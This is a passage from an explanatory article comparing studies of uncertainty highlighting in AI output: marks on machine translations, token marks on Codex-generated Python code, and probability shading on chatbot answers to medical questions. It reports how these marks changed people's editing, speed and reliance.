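| None | 19 | 79 | 24 | 77 |
| Model uncertainty | 42 | 77 | 18 | 66 |
| XCOMET | 28 | 71 | 30 | 104 |
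| Earlier corrections | 6 | 38 | 32 | 88 |

Italian translations were by far the best with marks based on earlier corrections, but Dutch translations were worse with those marks than with none. Marks based on model uncertainty showed the reverse pattern. No kind of mark was better than none in both languages, so the results don't support using any of them to improve quality in general.

Marking looked more helpful in a second test. Before computing the marks, the researchers planted 13 serious errors in the translations for each language, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and a missing negation. Translators corrected 44% of these errors without marks, 60% with uncertainty marks, 60% with XCOMET's marks and 63% with marks from earlier corrections.

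It is less clear that the marks caused this improvement. The uncertainty marks covered all the planted errors and XCOMET's marks covered only 62%, yet both groups corrected the same share. In one passage, the marks based on earlier corrections missed a wrong acronym in both languages, but the group that saw those marks corrected it 58% of the time, while the group without marks never did. In another, the Dutch and Italian translations left out the "no" from "no significant differences". The uncertainty marks covered this error in both languages, but only a third of the translators who saw them corrected it, compared with half of those who saw no marks. Seeing marks may have made translators more careful throughout the text, or the groups themselves may have differed.

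Planted errors are also unusually easy to detect using the model's probabilities. The researchers chose these words, so the model often assigns them low probability. In an ordinary translation error, the model generates the wrong word itself, sometimes with high probability. So even if a method finds every planted error, we can't infer much about how many of the model's own errors it would find.

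Most translators found the marks reasonably accurate but not useful, and said the marks had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would have missed. Even among the six who saw marks from earlier corrections, only one said they made the work faster and easier.

### Two kinds of marks on code

Errors in a computer program are often easier to agree on, because people can run the program. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers at a large American technology company three short Python tasks. Each task came with a flawed solution from Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and the programmers had up to ten minutes to fix it.

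Every programmer did one task without marks, one with marks on tokens whose probability was below about 0.69, and one with marks on tokens that people were likely to edit. To identify these tokens, the researchers had six other programmers correct the same solution and marked the tokens that at least four of them changed. They set the probability threshold so that both methods marked about the same amount of code.

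| Result | No marks | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Marked tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Same tokens left unchanged without marks | – | 76.8% | 53.5% |
| Usefulness of marks (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The programmers were about a minute faster with marks on likely edits than with marks on improbable tokens. The advantage over no marks was smaller and only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit makes all these figures harder to interpret, since 70% of the attempts with no marks or with marks on improbable tokens ran out of time, compared with 44% of those with marks on likely edits.

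The fourth and fifth rows separate the effect of marking tokens from the effect of which tokens were chosen. Even without marks, programmers were more likely to change the tokens in the last column, and marking those tokens made this more likely still. Marking improbable tokens hardly changed what people did with them. So a mark seems to work only if people can recognise the marked token as a possible mistake.

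One task was to write a number in base 7, and the Codex solution wrongly added a zero to every answer. The edit-based method marked only that zero, while the probability-based method marked correct tokens such as "class", "if", "else" and "return". In another task, the probability-based method missed Ruby-like syntax that doesn't work in Python and a function name that didn't match the instructions. The researchers observed that probabilities were often low where the model started a new block of code or introduced a variable name. Many continuations are reasonable at such points, so the probability is split among them, as it is among competing wordings.

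The edit-based marks had a large advantage, though, because they came from corrections of the same solutions used in the test. A product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues think companies could train such a predictor on records of how programmers edit suggested code, but their experiment doesn't show how accurate it would be. The QE4PE marks from earlier corrections had the same advantage but helped less consistently. This may be because six programmers fixing a program mostly have to change the same faulty tokens, while translators can disagree about whether a sentence needs changing.

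### Word marks compared with coarser displays

Editors and programmers expect to correct a draft, but people who ask a chatbot a question may only want to decide whether to believe the answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) studied this situation with 192 people in the United States. Most had a university degree, and none had a medical job.

Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, four of which were wrong. They could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding. A quarter of the participants saw no measure of uncertainty, and another quarter saw words shaded red according to their token probabilities. The third group saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and the fourth saw a single score for the whole answer. The model wrote both kinds of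 score.

People who saw uncertain words shaded agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no uncertainty (odds ratio 1.62 after adjusting for differences between people and questions). Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the model was correct and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the share of questions that people got right stayed at about 65%.

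The coarser displays did not increase agreement. Both lowered people's average confidence in their own decisions, from 4.25 out of 5 to 4.09 with a single score and 3.96 with scored steps. People also checked less when they saw the scored steps. They clicked on a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without any display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues think people may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking other sources. None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right.

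The level of detail may not be the only cause of these differences. The shading used token probabilities, while the other displays used scores that the model stated, and the translation results suggest that these two measures can be nearly unrelated. The diagram also included arguments for and against the answer, which gave people more to read and think about. The experiment compares three plausible designs, and its results might change with better-calibrated numbers or with questions that people can check more easily.

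### Harmless words and unmarked errors

Every mark on a correct word takes some attention, and after enough of them people may stop looking at the marks. One programmer called the probability marks "noise" and ignored them completely. A QE4PE translator described the marks as "more of an eye distraction" because many of them weren't on mistakes. Some participants in the medical study also found the shaded words distracting, while others used them to decide what to check. Even when the marks were based on earlier corrections, the QE4PE translators left much of the marked text unchanged, 63% in Italian and 74% in Dutch.

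A higher threshold would remove many of these marks, but also some marks on errors. This matters because people can take a missing mark as a sign that the text is right, as several of the programmers told Vasconcelos and colleagues they had done with code. The same habit could explain why shaded words increased agreement with wrong medical answers. Most words in a fluent answer have high probabilities, so most of the text stays unmarked, including plausible false statements.

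The Dutch results in QE4PE are also consistent with this. The ratios that Sarti and colleagues report imply that translators who saw marks changed about 6% to 8% of the unmarked text, while those who worked without marks changed 11% to 12% of the same text. But the Italian translators edited unmarked text more when they had marks, so the Dutch pattern may again reflect differences between the people in each group.

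Marks on code can't show that something is missing. In the base 7 task, deleting the extra zero was enough to pass all the tests, but the program still failed in one special case it had never handled. Three of the nine programmers with marks on likely edits submitted this incomplete version, as did three of ten with probability marks and two of eleven without marks. The marks didn't clearly make this mistake more common, but among the programmers who made it, those with marks on likely edits submitted after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with 7.5 without marks and 9.1 with probability marks. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest putting a symbol in the margin where something may be missing.

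A predictor trained on people's edits will also learn not to mark the kinds of bugs that programmers regularly overlook, because they leave those bugs unchanged in the training data.
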